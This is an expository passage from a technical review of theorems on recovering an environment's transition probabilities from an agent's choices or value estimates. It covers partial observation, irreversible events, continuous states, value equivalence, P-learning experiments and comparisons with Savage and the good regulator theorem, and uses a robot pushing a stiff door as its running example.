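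The proof uses a symmetry between actions. Suppose that, in each state where two policies choose different actions, we swap the transition probabilities of those actions. An environment in which one policy was optimal becomes one in which the other is. The swap preserves the volume of any set of environments, so every policy is optimal in an equal share of them. Almost every environment has only one optimal policy, so these shares hardly overlap. With m actions in each of S states, there are m^S policies, so learning which one is optimal narrows the possible environments to one part in m^S, which amounts to S log₂ m bits of information. Harwood and colleagues extend the result to other starting beliefs that also treat the actions alike.

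In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the policy supplies about 46 bits in total, which is less than half a bit for each of the 100 rows in the transition table. A single run of Algorithm 1 with ten trials distinguishes 11 switching points and can supply up to 3.5 bits about one entry.

With two states and a reward for finding the door open, the optimal policy shows only which action is more likely to lead to an open door from each state, not how likely it is to do so. A questioner gets the same kind of comparison from a myopic agent, although the agent here may be planning over an unlimited future.

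Harwood and colleagues' theorem requires an exactly optimal policy and does not recover transition probabilities, although Nayebi cites them alongside work on explicit recovery.

### Assumptions and rates

This table compares the results for fully observed environments. N is the number of trials, and the rates leave out constants.

| Result | Policy | Competence assumed | Choice in each goal | Error |
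|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues, Theorem 1 | deterministic | failure rate below 1 on every goal | at most k successes, or more than k | 1/√N |
| Cifuentes, Theorem 2 | random | failure rate below 1/2 on every goal | at most k successes, or more than k | 1/√N |
| Nayebi, Theorem 1 | random | average regret δ̄ on the either-or goals | at most k successes, or more than k | 1/√N + δ̄, on average over transitions |
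| Khetarpal and colleagues, Theorem 1 | deterministic | regret below ζ, with independent exceptions | at most k successes, or more than k | 1/√N, with high probability |
| Cifuentes, Theorem 4 | deterministic | failure rate below 1/2 on goals of width two | r successes in a row, or N failures in a row | log N/N |
| *World Models in Pieces*, Theorem 3.2 | deterministic | failure rate δ below 1/2 on goals for one transition | exactly r successes, or exactly r + 1 | 1/N + δ |
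| Harwood and colleagues | deterministic, current state only | optimal for one reward | none | no estimate; log₂ m bits per state |

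## What the environment must be like: full observation, finite states and a way back

All the recovery proofs so far require that the agent can repeat the tested action as often as the goal demands, that every trial has the same chance of success, and that no outcome makes the remaining trials harder to complete. The assumptions about the environment are there to guarantee these conditions. If one of the assumptions fails, the agent's choice may depend on more than the probability the questioner wants to know.

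### When the agent cannot see the state

Richens and colleagues' method for returning to the tested state looks up the best action for the current state, so a robot that can't observe its state because its camera is broken could not use it. They left open what an agent would have to learn about an environment it only partly observes.

Cifuentes's Theorem 3 answers this for goals that refer to the true states. In his setting, each state produces an observation with some probability, and the policy takes the history of observations and actions as input. One of his examples is a sensor that sometimes reports only that it has failed. According to the theorem, his error bound for random agents with a failure rate below one half holds unchanged in this setting.

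The proof only has to show that the best achievable chances of the two claims are still the binomial tails. Cifuentes considers a policy that takes the right marker and then picks every action at random. At the door, a robot following this policy eventually pushes while the door is shut, and each such push opens it with probability 0.3. Its other actions don't count as trials. Because the environment is finite and communicating, the robot completes all N trials with probability 1. Ten trials take it about 27 steps on average, compared with about 17 for a robot that can see, but the goal has no deadline, so the delay doesn't matter. The blind robot therefore produces each sequence of trial outcomes with the same probability as the sighted one. No policy can do better, since hiding the state from an agent cannot raise its best chance.

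Moving at random is useful because a fixed rule can get stuck. Cifuentes gives an example with two states that look the same but require different actions. A deterministic agent that reacts only to its current observation takes the same action in both and never gets past them, while a random one eventually does.

He calls the theorem "somewhat counterintuitive" because it applies even if every state looks the same. A blind robot that is optimal at the stiff door must still wait at k = 2 and push at k = 3 in the goals with ten trials, even though it may never find out whether it has succeeded.

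The theorem doesn't specify where the robot's knowledge comes from. A designer might have measured the door and built the answer in. Or a trainer might have told the robot after each attempt whether it had succeeded, which gives it information even if the robot never sees the door. Without any such source, a blind robot could be competent at these goals only by luck.

In a partly observed environment, the recovered table is also only part of the model, because it leaves out how states produce observations. The procedure cannot recover this, since the chance of completing the trials does not depend on it. A robot could answer every question about the door correctly and still be unable to recognise a shut door in a camera image. To plan with its camera, it would need to know both the transition probabilities and how states produce images.

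Cifuentes warns that a time penalty could undo the theorem. With one, moving at random would no longer be optimal. A penalty distorts the answers even for a sighted robot. Suppose success after t steps is worth only 0.9^t. Each opening adds two steps on average while the robot waits for the door to shut, which makes "few openings" more attractive. With many trials, an optimal robot behaves as if the door opened on 26% of pushes instead of 30%. If the robot is also partly blind, the size of this distortion depends on what it can see.

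### Goals about observations

Theorem 3 is compatible with Nayebi's result, although the two seem to conflict, because they concern different goals. Nayebi writes that under partial observation, low regret does not imply that the underlying transition probabilities can be recovered, unless the environment has additional structure. He states his goals in terms of what the agent observes. Cifuentes states goals in terms of the true states, so only someone who can see those states can judge success. Nayebi describes Cifuentes's result as one "under fully observed goals".

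Cifuentes agrees that his conclusion fails for goals of that kind. If every state looks the same, the optimal policies for goals about observations do not depend on the transition probabilities. He leaves open which transitions could be recovered in less extreme cases.

Some hidden facts make no difference to any observation. Suppose the door has a hidden latch that is set at random before every push, with equal chances of being engaged or free. The door opens on 10% of pushes when the latch is engaged and on 50% when it is free. The robot then sees exactly what it would see at a plain door that opens on 30% of pushes. No goal about observations can distinguish the two doors, though a goal that includes the latch's position could.

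Nayebi therefore asks what the agent must be able to predict. He defines a test as a fixed sequence of actions together with a set of outcomes, such as "push four times and see the door open at least once". Before the actions run, the agent bets on whether the outcome will be in that set. It places the bet with a "report bit", an extra output that does not affect the environment, instead of the marker action, which could disturb the hidden state. Since the test has a fixed length, the agent needs no way back and deadlines are not a problem.

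The agent in these tests only forecasts. Nayebi argues that the report bit involves no loss of generality, because any agent can commit internally to one of two plans before it acts. But the tests are even less like ordinary tasks than the either-or goals are, since those goals at least require the agent to carry out the trials.

The predictive state is the set of probabilities of all these tests, given the history so far. It describes the agent's situation entirely by what the agent would observe if it took various actions. As with the either-or goals, an agent with low average regret must usually bet correctly when the odds are clearly uneven.

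This has a consequence for memory. Change the latch so that it settles at random only when the door swings shut, and then stays put until the door next opens. The robot now faces a shut door in two situations:

- The door has just swung shut. The chance that it opens at least once in the next four pushes is 64%.
- The robot has already pushed ten times without success. The latch is then almost certainly engaged, and the chance falls to 35%.

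The robot sees the same shut door in both cases, but the right bets are opposite. If it remembers nothing, it has to bet the same way both times, and its average shortfall is at least 22%.

Nayebi's memory theorem generalises this calculation. He draws pairs of histories that end in the same observation, along with a test. Let q be the probability that the agent's memory is the same for both histories even though the right bets are opposite, each by a margin of at least γ. Then

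average regret ≥ q · 2γ/(1 + 2γ).

In the example, γ is about 0.14, so the bound is 0.22 if q = 1 and 0.022 if only one draw in ten is of this kind. An agent with average regret below the bound must have a memory that separates more of these histories. The bound does not require it to separate a history after which an opening is 60% likely from one after which it is 90% likely, because the right bet is the same.

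Single bets cannot reveal that difference either. Nayebi proves this with an environment of four hidden states. The agent starts in one of two states that look the same. It then sees only zeros if it started in one, and only ones if it started in the other. If zeros have probability r, the best bet on each test is the same for every r between one half and 1. A questioner who sees all the optimal bets learns that zeros are more likely, but not by how much.

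He fixes this by offering the agent a choice between the test and a lottery with a known chance λ of winning. The questioner repeats the choice for K evenly spaced values of λ and averages the agent's probabilities of choosing the test. The mean squared error of this estimate is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²), where δ̄ is the average regret over all the choices. With an optimal agent and K = 50, the error is at most 0.01.

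Small errors in an agent's model add little regret in these choices. A robot that believes the stiff door opens on 40% of pushes chooses wrongly only when λ lies between 0.3 and 0.4, where the door and the lottery are nearly equally good. Its average regret is about 0.014, compared with 0.073 on the either-or goals with a hundred trials. Choices involving the lottery reveal a probability without repeated trials, but low regret on them is weaker evidence of an accurate model than low regret on the either-or goals.

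The questioner must also repeat the procedure for every history and test. Nayebi's Theorem 4 avoids this when the predictions for a small set of core tests linearly determine all the others. It recovers the rule that updates those core predictions after each action and observation. But the conditions are demanding, since with three core tests, two actions and two observations, the average regret must be below about 0.3% even in a favourable case.

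### When there is no way back

In the four-state counterexample, the choice between zeros and ones is random and happens only once, so the agent gets no second trial. The same difficulty arises under full observation if the environment is not communicating, meaning that some states cannot be reached from others. Nayebi says he assumes a communicating environment to rule out permanently isolated regions, not realistic control problems. But many ordinary tasks include irreversible steps.

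Suppose the stiff door stays open permanently once it opens. The robot can push again after a failure but not after a success. In a goal with ten trials, only two sequences are possible: ten failures, with probability 0.028, and nine failures followed by an opening, with probability 0.012. Every other sequence would require the door to shut again after opening.

At k = 0 an optimal robot therefore bets on "no openings", and the questioner's estimate is 0. More trials don't help, because both bets share the same run of failures, after which the robot still compares 0.7 with 0.3. Every door that opens on fewer than half of pushes gets an estimate of 0. With a thousand trials and an optimal robot, the 2025 formula would limit the error to 0.0145, but the actual error is 0.3.

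None of the papers works through this case, but the binomial formula shows what happens in general. Suppose that every opening multiplies the robot's prospects of completing the remaining trials by a factor β, while a failure leaves them unchanged. With many trials, an optimal robot then switches as if the door's probability were

pβ / (pβ + 1 − p).

| After an opening | β | Estimate for the stiff door |
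|---|---|---|
| The door swings shut again, and there is no deadline | 1 | 0.30 |
| The door swings shut again, but success loses a tenth of its value at every step | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| One time in three, the robot can never return | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| The door never shuts again | 0 | 0 |

The theorem distinguishes a very unlikely return from an impossible one. If an open door shuts only once in a million steps, the environment is still communicating, β is 1, and an optimal robot reveals the full 0.3, though it may have to wait several million steps to complete ten trials. For any robot with limited time, this door is practically the same as one that never shuts, and with the time penalty above, the estimate falls almost to zero. The assumption of a way back is therefore only as realistic as the assumption that the robot has no deadline.

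Someone who can reset the door may restore the way back. If a technician shuts the door again whenever the robot asks, the technician counts as part of the environment, and the original proof applies.

Without a reset, the questioner could compare the one-way event with a repeatable event of known probability. This is an inference from the definitions, not a published result. How well the comparison works depends on whether the agent can try again after a failure.

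Placing a fair coin next to the door that stays open makes it possible to estimate p. The robot chooses between "a hundred failed pushes in a row" and "M heads in a row", which have probabilities 0.7^100 and 0.5^M. An optimal robot chooses the coin up to M = 51 and the door from M = 52, which places p between 0.298 and 0.303. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 can misplace the switch by at most one toss. This error matters less as the number of pushes grows, so longer goals again give a more accurate estimate. The coin's probability does not have to be known in advance, since Algorithm 1 can recover it first.

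Suppose instead that the first push either opens or jams the door for good, so the robot gets only one trial. The questioner can combine several coin tosses into a lottery with almost any chance of winning, much like Nayebi's threshold bets, and an optimal robot's choices reveal p as precisely as the questioner likes.

If an imperfect robot has a failure rate of 0.5 and switches at a lottery chance of 0.3, p may lie anywhere from 0.15 to 0.6, and adding more coin tosses does not narrow this range.

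No other goals could remove this limit. A robot might believe that p is 0.4 when it is really 0.3, but otherwise plan perfectly. Each possible course of events includes the decisive push at most once, so the true probability of that course is between 0.75 and 1.17 times what the robot believes. The robot's chance of achieving any goal is therefore at least 0.75/1.17, or 64%, of the best achievable chance, however deep the goal is. A questioner who knows only that the robot's failure rate is at most 0.36 cannot tell whether p is 0.3 or 0.4.

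Richens and colleagues' conclusion that long goals can make up for a high failure rate therefore does not hold for events that an agent can attempt only once.

### Large, infinite and continuous environments

A finite environment can still have an enormous number of states. A binary search with a hundred trials takes about 14,000 queries to cover the 2,000 transitions in the 2025 simulation.

A corridor with 20 doors, each open or shut, has 2^20 states, or about a million. With five actions, there are about 5.5 trillion possible transitions. The same search would take 38 trillion queries, or more than a year at a million queries per second. Cifuentes's goals of width two shorten each query but don't reduce the number of transitions.

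Accuracy is a further problem. Suppose that at each step each of the 20 doors is equally likely to end up open or shut, independently of the others. Each possible next state then has a probability of about one in a million. With a hundred trials, an optimal agent gives an estimate of zero for every transition to a different state, so the procedure assigns the remaining probability, which is 1, to staying in the same state. The recovered table therefore predicts that no door will ever move, even though almost every entry is correct to within one in a million. Getting nonzero estimates for the transitions to other states would take about 727,000 trials.

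A questioner who knows more about the environment can avoid this. A sub-goal can be any set of states, so the questioner can ask whether door 7 will be open at the next step, whatever the other doors do. That probability is one half and easy to recover. If each door's next position depends only on the action, its own position and those of two neighbours, the questioner needs to recover only 20 × 5 × 8 = 800 probabilities for the whole corridor. The binomial argument should still work, because every trial still has the same chance of success. But the questioner has to know in advance which doors affect one another, and the doors must move independently given the current state and action. The papers do not develop this approach.

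With infinitely many states, the agent may never return, even if it can reach every state from every other. Suppose that each opening puts the robot one step down an endless corridor, where it moves further away with probability 0.6 and back towards the door with probability 0.4, whatever it does. The robot can return from any point in the corridor, but after each opening the probability that it ever does is only two thirds. In the table above, this is the case where the estimate falls to 0.22. In a finite communicating environment, the robot could not keep moving away for ever.

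Continuous states cause a more basic problem. If a door can stand at any angle, the chance that it stops at exactly 31.4 degrees is usually zero, and so is the chance that it ever returns to exactly the same angle, so a table of probabilities for single states makes no sense. Similar states can be grouped together, but trials in the same group may then have different chances of success. Methods that use an agent's value estimates instead of its choices can handle continuous states.

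For example, a robot might open the door on 20% of pushes near the hinge and 40% near the handle, while the questioner's description records only that the door is shut. The robot can push near the handle if it has bet on many openings and near the hinge if it has bet on few. With a hundred pushes and k = 30, it can make either bet succeed with a probability above 97%. A nearly optimal robot may therefore choose either, and longer goals make both bets safer. The estimate can fall anywhere between 0.2 and 0.4, even though the robot knows both probabilities exactly.

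### When the probabilities change

The proof multiplies by p once for every success, so p must stay the same from trial to trial. If the door opens on 20% of pushes in winter and 40% in summer, the robot can again choose its odds, because the goal has no deadline and a robot that has bet on many openings can wait for summer.

The questioner could fix this by including the season in the state. "Shut in winter" and "shut in summer" are then separate states with their own rows in the table, and both recur every year.

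Wear is harder to deal with. Suppose the door loosens with use, so that its chance of opening rises from 20% on the first push to 40% on the tenth. An optimal robot in a goal with ten trials switches at k = 3, which gives an estimate of 0.3, the average over the ten pushes. A longer goal gives a more precise average, but it covers a longer period and so is a worse guide to how stiff the door is now.

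Including the number of past pushes in the state makes the probabilities constant again. But the count only goes up, so the robot can never return to the state it was in before a push. It can attempt each push of a door, such as the eighth, only once, so longer goals cannot make up for its failure rate.

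## Recovery from value estimates instead of choices

Many trained agents have a Q-value for every combination of state, action and goal, which estimates how much reward the agent will collect if it takes the action now and follows its policy afterwards. Someone with access to the agent's internals can read these values directly. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (June 2026), Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, including Richens, compute a transition model from Q-values and prove under what conditions only one model fits them.

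### One equation for each goal

In this setting a goal is a reward function. It assigns a number to each state, and the agent collects that number whenever it arrives there. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for every step of delay. Arriving in state s′ is then worth

M(s′, g) = r(s′, g) + γ · V(s′, g),

where r is the reward on arrival for goal g and V is the value of carrying on from s′, averaged over the actions the policy takes there. The Bellman equation says that the Q-value of an action is the average of these next-state values, weighted by how likely each next state is:

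Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · M(s′, g).

Q-learning, the standard way to train goal-conditioned agents, uses transitions from the environment to adjust the Q-values until the two sides of the Bellman equation agree. Letcher and colleagues instead treat the Q-values as fixed and solve for the transition probabilities P. For a given state and action, each goal gives one linear equation in the same unknown probabilities.

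Take the stiff door with γ = 0.5 and a reward of 1 for each arrival in "open". For a robot that always pushes the shut door, the correct values are 0.667 when the door is shut and 0.889 when it is open. The next-state values are therefore 1.444 for "open" and 0.333 for "shut". Pushing the shut door has a Q-value of 0.667, so

0.667 = 1.444p + 0.333(1 − p),

which gives p = 0.3. One ordinary goal is enough here because the door has only two states.

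Now suppose a push leaves the door open, ajar or shut with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The table gives made-up next-state values for three goals.

| Goal | Open | Ajar | Shut | Q-value of pushing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.40 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 |

Goals A and B are enough to recover the probabilities. Goal A implies that the chance of "open" is 0.4 minus half the chance of "ajar", and goal B implies that the chance of "shut" is 0.9 minus twice the chance of "ajar". The three chances must add up to 1, so "ajar" has probability 0.2, "open" has 0.3, and "shut" has 0.5.

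Goals A and C are not enough to determine the probabilities. Their equations add up to the rule that the probabilities sum to 1, so C provides no new information. The door might open fully on 40% of pushes and never stop ajar, or it might stop ajar on 80% and never open fully. Both tables produce the same Q-values.

### Different models with the same values

This ambiguity is called value equivalence. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) define two models as value equivalent if they produce the same results in the Bellman equation for a given set of policies and value functions. They consider this useful because an agent with limited capacity can learn a simpler model that keeps only what it needs for planning. They cite MuZero, a DeepMind system that plays Go, chess and Atari games, as one of the idea's successes.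 *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) likewise argues that conventional model learning may spend effort on irrelevant parts of the environment.

The drawback appears when someone uses such a model for another purpose. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He et al., 2023) reports that MuZero's model was poor at evaluating policies it had not seen, which limited how much planning could improve on the existing policy. MuZero's search partly compensates by favouring actions that its policy already rates as likely, for which the model is more accurate.

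Value equivalence is an obstacle to recovering the environment. Letcher and colleagues extract models with their P-learning method, which starts from a guess at the transition probabilities and adjusts it until the Bellman equation fits the agent's Q-values as well as possible. It needs no data from the environment. They prove that, for a finite table, P-learning converges to the best-fitting solution closest to the initial guess. With goals A and C, that solution leaves the guessed probability of "ajar" unchanged. Starting from one third for each outcome, P-learning would return 0.233, 0.333 and 0.433, which looks like a normal transition table even though the middle entry is just the initial guess.

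Adding policies or discount factors does not generally solve the problem. Suppose a robot leaves a room through one of three one-way exits, into rooms that give a reward of 0, 0.5 or 1 per step forever. An action that always leads to the 0.5 room has the same value as one that leads to each of the other two rooms half the time. Changing the discount factor rescales all three rooms' values in the same proportion, and no policy can affect what happens after the exit. Letcher and colleagues prove that environments with this ambiguity exist for any reward function and any number of states from four up. A second goal with suitable rewards would distinguish the two actions.

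### How many goals are enough

In a deterministic environment, each action leads to a single next state, so the Q-value equals that state's next-state value. If every state has a different next-state value, a questioner can identify the next state by finding the one whose value matches the Q-value. One goal is therefore enough for almost every reward function, meaning that a randomly drawn one works with probability 1.

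The exceptions include a very common type of reward, one given only for reaching a goal. In a maze where the goal is the exit, a cell's value depends only on its distance from the exit, so cells at equal distances have the same value. Adding a little random noise to the rewards breaks these ties. A bell-shaped reward centered on the target also works for almost every target position.

In *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, Adamczyk (2025) had already shown how to infer dynamics from a single converged value function. According to Letcher and colleagues, the result covers only deterministic environments and requires an assumption, rarely met in practice, about how strongly values differ between states.

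If transitions are random, the general theorem requires at least as many goals as states. Almost any set of reward functions of that size works. The usual set of goals, "reach state 1", "reach state 2" and so on, also works for all but a finite number of discount factors. The paper gives a three-state example in which these goals fail only at γ = 1/√2 (about 0.71).

Fewer goals are enough if each action has few possible outcomes. If an action can lead to at most N states and the questioner knows which ones, N − 1 goals with generic rewards suffice, as in the example with A and B. If the questioner does not know which ones, 2N − 1 suffice. N is 5 in the 20-state environment of the 2025 simulation, so four goals are enough if the questioner knows the possible outcomes, and nine if not.

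These results assume exact Q-values. For inexact ones, let ε be the largest total error, summed over goals, for any state and action. In a deterministic environment, the recovered model is still exactly right if

ε < Δ / (2(1 + γm)),

where m is the number of actions and Δ is the smallest difference between the next-state values of two states, again summed over goals. With four actions and γ = 0.99, the errors must stay below about a tenth of that difference. (The theorem as printed multiplies by 1 + γm where its proof divides. The printed version cannot be right, since the same theorem says that recovery can fail once ε reaches Δ/2.)

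For random transitions, the error in the recovered probabilities is at most proportional to ε. The constant of proportionality can be large because the probabilities depend on differences between next-state values, which may be small compared with the values themselves. If the robot overrates pushing the shut door by 1%, the estimate for the stiff door moves from 0.30 to 0.304 with γ = 0.5, but to 0.43 with γ = 0.99. The error is larger with γ = 0.99 because the values are then about 37, while the next-state values of "open" and "shut" still differ by only about 1.2.

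*World Value Functions* (2022) inferred transitions by solving the Bellman equations for an agent that had learned to reach every cell of a grid of rooms. Some of the inferred next cells were wrong because the learned values were not close enough to optimal. Restricting both the goals and the candidate next cells to the neighbourhood of the current cell gave usable results. A companion paper from the same year used the inferred transitions to speed up the agent's training, but warned that this does harm at the start, when the values are still wrong.

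### Continuous states

The choice-based proofs don't apply to a door that can stop at any angle, but the Bellman equation still holds because it describes a single step and doesn't require the agent to repeat anything.

For deterministic environments, Letcher and colleagues consider goals of the form "come within distance σ of this point", where the episode ends on arrival. Only one model fits the value estimates if the target points cover the whole state space and a margin of width σ around it. For any two possible next states, some target region then contains one but not the other. Arriving in that region is worth 1, and arriving anywhere else is worth at most γ because the agent needs at least one more step. Two different next states therefore cannot have the same value for every goal.

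Covering the state space takes infinitely many goals. With bell-shaped rewards and episodes that end near the target, finitely many are enough, but the number the paper's construction needs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In d dimensions, almost any 2d + 1 goals with bell-shaped rewards are enough if episodes do not end at the target, the value function is smooth enough, and the agent follows the same policy for every goal. For example, five goals would be enough for a car described by its position and velocity.

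With random transitions, bell-shaped goals only need to fill a small region of the space, while goals with a sharp boundary must again cover all of it. Both results require the agent to follow the same policy for every goal. The question is still open for agents that change their behaviour with the goal. The theorems for continuous spaces also assume exact Q-values and give no error bounds.

### Experiments with agents trained without a model

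The agents in the 2025 simulation planned with an explicit transition model. Letcher and colleagues instead used a variant of deep Q-learning to train neural networks to predict Q-values, then extracted the transition models. They ran training ten times for each setting. Extraction took less than ten seconds, compared with a few minutes for training.

The first experiments used FourRooms, a grid with 68 open cells and four actions. In the deterministic version, one goal with noisy rewards was enough to recover every transition exactly. In a windy version, the agent moved in the chosen direction half the time and was blown to one side or the other the rest of the time. With four goals, the recovered model was good enough that policies trained entirely inside it came within about 1% of the best possible return on two new tasks. The extraction procedure used prior knowledge that each move ends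 in the same cell or one of its four neighbours.

In a third version, four cells teleported the agent to a random cell in the opposite room. The general theorem requires 68 goals here, but 20 gave policies within about 0.1% of optimal. The deterministic behavior of all the other cells helps explain why so few were enough. One of the two test tasks also made the teleporting cells fatal, so a good policy only had to avoid them, and it didn't matter where they led.

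Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, is a harder test because its state is continuous. The agent trained on only four goals, each a position for the fingertip. Its Q-values were inaccurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, yet the recovered model's error was 0.00012. Policies trained inside this model were close to optimal at reaching a particular pair of joint angles, a particular pair of joint speeds, and a point twice as far away as any training goal. The agent had never received a reward that depended directly on speed.

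The theorems do not explain how such inaccurate values gave such an accurate model. Given the form of the goals, some errors may cancel. Away from the target there is no reward on arrival, so the Bellman equation reduces to an action's value being γ times the value of the next state. An agent that halves all its values for some goal still satisfies this equation there.

Among 42 networks of different sizes trained on Reacher, those that earned more reward almost always contained more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error. This fits the theory, but only network size varied, and size could improve both reward and model accuracy.

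The last environment was MountainCar, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Four position goals gave a model with a normalised error of 0.0067. The paper does not compare this with the error of a trivial model that predicts no change. The car moves at most 0.07 per step on a track 1.8 long, so if the researchers normalised by the variance of the states, as is usual, the trivial model would have an error of about 0.006. The low error alone is therefore weak evidence that the recovered model is accurate. Policies trained inside the model provide better evidence, because they did well on three new tasks, such as reaching the top without exceeding a speed limit, and they could not have learned to do so in a model where nothing moves.

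A second car trained on four velocity goals gave nearly the same model, about 42 times closer to the first car's model than to the true dynamics. Letcher and colleagues suggest that agents trained on a few goals about some variables tend to learn the dynamics of all the variables involved. But they built both models as corrections to the assumption that the next state equals the current one, which may explain some of the similarity. They compared the recovered models only with the true environment and optimal policies, so it is unknown whether another extraction method would do better.

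### Competence or accurate values

Unlike the choice-based theorems, which require the agent to succeed, the value-based theorems hold for any policy, as long as the Q-values are accurate for that policy. Suppose a robot always waits in front of the shut door and so never gets through. If it correctly values a single push at 0.4 and an open door at 0.667, the Bellman equation with γ = 0.5 still gives p = 0.3.

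Conversely, good behaviour does not guarantee correct values. If the robot that always pushes doubled all its Q-values, it would rank its actions as before and behave the same way, but the recovered probability would be 0.55.

Extraction produces a model even when the Q-values are meaningless. With as many goals as states, almost any set of Q-values has exactly one best-fitting model, although some of its "probabilities" may be negative. So a unique model is not evidence that the agent has learned anything about the environment. Whether it has depends on the accuracy of its Q-values.

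This method requires accurate values, but it lets the questioner use much simpler goals. Letcher and colleagues calculate that the number of goals the 2025 theorem requires is the goal depth times the number of entries in the transition table, which is 2,000 times the depth in the 20-state environment. The environment also doesn't have to let the agent return to earlier states. If the stiff door stays open permanently once it opens, an optimal agent's either-or choices give an estimate of 0, but its Q-values for the goal "open" still give 0.3.

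Choices under rewards that depend only on the current state and action would not be enough to recover the transition table, even if the questioner could try every such reward. *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (2026) contains a formula that converts one transition table into another, and substituting it into the Bellman equation shows that both tables have the same optimal actions for all of these rewards. With γ = 0.5, for example, the stiff door has the same optimal actions as a second door that opens on 40% of pushes and always swings shut at the next step. If the robot receives a reward of 1 for each step the door is open and loses c for each push, an optimal robot pushes either door when c is below 0.2 and waits when c is above 0.2. Q-values do distinguish the doors, since for the goal "open" the value of an open door is 0.889 for the stiff door and 0.333 for the second. Either-or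 goals can also distinguish them, because they can require the agent to keep count over many trials, which a reward for the current state and action cannot do.

The value-based method requires access to the agent's Q-values, policy, reward functions and discount factor, whereas Algorithm 1 requires only its first actions. Many agents never learn Q-values, and Letcher and colleagues exclude those agents and partly observed environments. They also have not tested P-learning in very large finite environments.

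## What the recovered model describes and what has been inferred from it

A transition table extracted from an agent may describe the environment or the agent's beliefs about it. Theorem 1 is about the environment, whatever the agent believes. Many of the broader conclusions that Richens and colleagues draw depend on this difference.

### The door and the robot's belief about it

Suppose a robot wrongly believes that the stiff door opens half the time but otherwise reasons perfectly. With ten pushes, it waits up to k = 4 and pushes from k = 5 on, so Algorithm 1 returns 0.5. This matches the robot's belief exactly but differs from the door's true opening probability by 0.2. The theorem still holds, because its error bound is 0.34 at the robot's failure rate of 0.82.

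Richens and colleagues turn this second reading into a variant of the theorem by changing only the condition on the agent. Let M be the agent's own model, and Pr_M the chance of success according to M. The new condition is

Pr_M(ψ | π, s₀) ≥ (1 − δ) · max Pr_M(ψ | π′, s₀).

The agent now has to do nearly as well as possible in the world it imagines. The same proof applies, and Algorithm 1 returns the probabilities in M with the same error bound. The failure rate δ now measures how well the agent acts on its own model, so a poor planner can have a δ above zero. If the robot that believes the probability is 0.5 only has to achieve at least half the best chance of success its model offers, it switches at k = 4, 5 or 6, and the estimate lies between 0.4 and 0.6.

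M must also satisfy the theorem's assumptions about environments. For example, a robot that wrongly believes an open door never shuts again would accept "no openings" at once, and the questioner would estimate 0 even if the robot had the right figure for pushing.

This variant can't be evidence that an agent has a model, because it assumes one. It also needs an assumption about how the agent plans, which the choices can't justify. Suppose another robot has the correct 0.3 stored in memory, but its planner doesn't use that figure and instead counts how many orders of events each side of the goal contains. This robot also switches at k = 5. Its answers match those of the robot that believes the figure is 0.5, so the questioner can't tell from them which robot has the false belief.

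If an agent meets both conditions, its beliefs must be roughly true, since the same estimate is then close to both the belief and the door. With a hundred trials and both failure rates at 0.5, each distance is at most about 0.07, so the belief is within about 0.14 of the truth. (This is an inference from the two bounds, not a published theorem.)

### Savage and the good regulator

Decision theorists have an older way of inferring beliefs from choices, the representation theorem. The best-known one is by the statistician Leonard Savage (1954). John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had earlier taken probabilities as given and derived utilities from preferences. Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences, as *On rereading Savage* (2021) explains. His theorem starts with an agent's preferences over all acts (Denti 2015, *Subjective Expected Utility*), each of which assigns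 a consequence to every possible state of the world. If the preferences obey certain axioms of rationality, the agent chooses as if maximising expected utility under one particular set of probabilities.

Savage's axioms require the agent to rank every possible act. Ten pushes at the door have 1,024 possible sequences of outcomes. If the only consequences are "prize" and "no prize", the agent must rank 2^1,024 acts, which is more than 10^308. By contrast, Algorithm 1 needs the agent's answers to at most ten goals. Richens and colleagues also note that a policy reveals only the most preferred action, not a full ranking, and that most current AI systems violate Savage's axioms.

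Their main objection is that a model fitted in this way may have nothing to do with learning. For example, an observer can describe a robot that tosses a coin before every action as believing that pushing and waiting have the same effect, and therefore as indifferent between them. This description fits everything the robot does, but the robot has learned nothing, and the belief is false for the stiff door. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* says that even when an agent satisfies the axioms, the derived probabilities need not be its actual beliefs, although they are probably the best explanation of its preferences.

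Theorem 1 avoids this by requiring success in the real environment, and the later proofs for random agents exclude the coin-tossing robot.

The good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby has a different weakness. It does not require the regulator to reconstruct anything about the system, as John Wentworth points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*. A robot that only has to keep the door open, for example, can push in every state without representing how stiff the door is. Yet Conant and Ashby's summary claims that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible "must be isomorphic with the system being regulated". Wentworth calls their title and summary perhaps the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper.

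Thobani argues in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that this notion of a model is far too permissive. On his account, a model must make predictions that represent parts of the system and that the agent can use.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, keep the broad claim but change what "model" means. They prove that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs that it updates in response to its sensors. These beliefs are partly the observer's choice and may be trivial. For instance, an agent with only one internal state can have only one belief.

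The either-or goals rule out constant policies. At k = 0, a robot that always pushes is betting that the door will stay shut ten times in a row. It succeeds with probability 0.028 when 0.972 was achievable, a shortfall of 97%. Nayebi has to rule out constant policies with an explicit condition: the tests must include a share where "yes" is clearly the better bet and a share where "no" is. Otherwise an agent could score well by always giving the same answer.

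### What the table leaves open about causes

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question. The lowest is about what tends to occur together, the next about what happens if someone intervenes, and the highest about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. The recovered table belongs to the middle level. Nayebi's Corollary 1 shows that the table gives the approximate effects of interventions if choosing an action has the same effect as setting it from outside. If the two effects differ, he adds the difference to the error bound.

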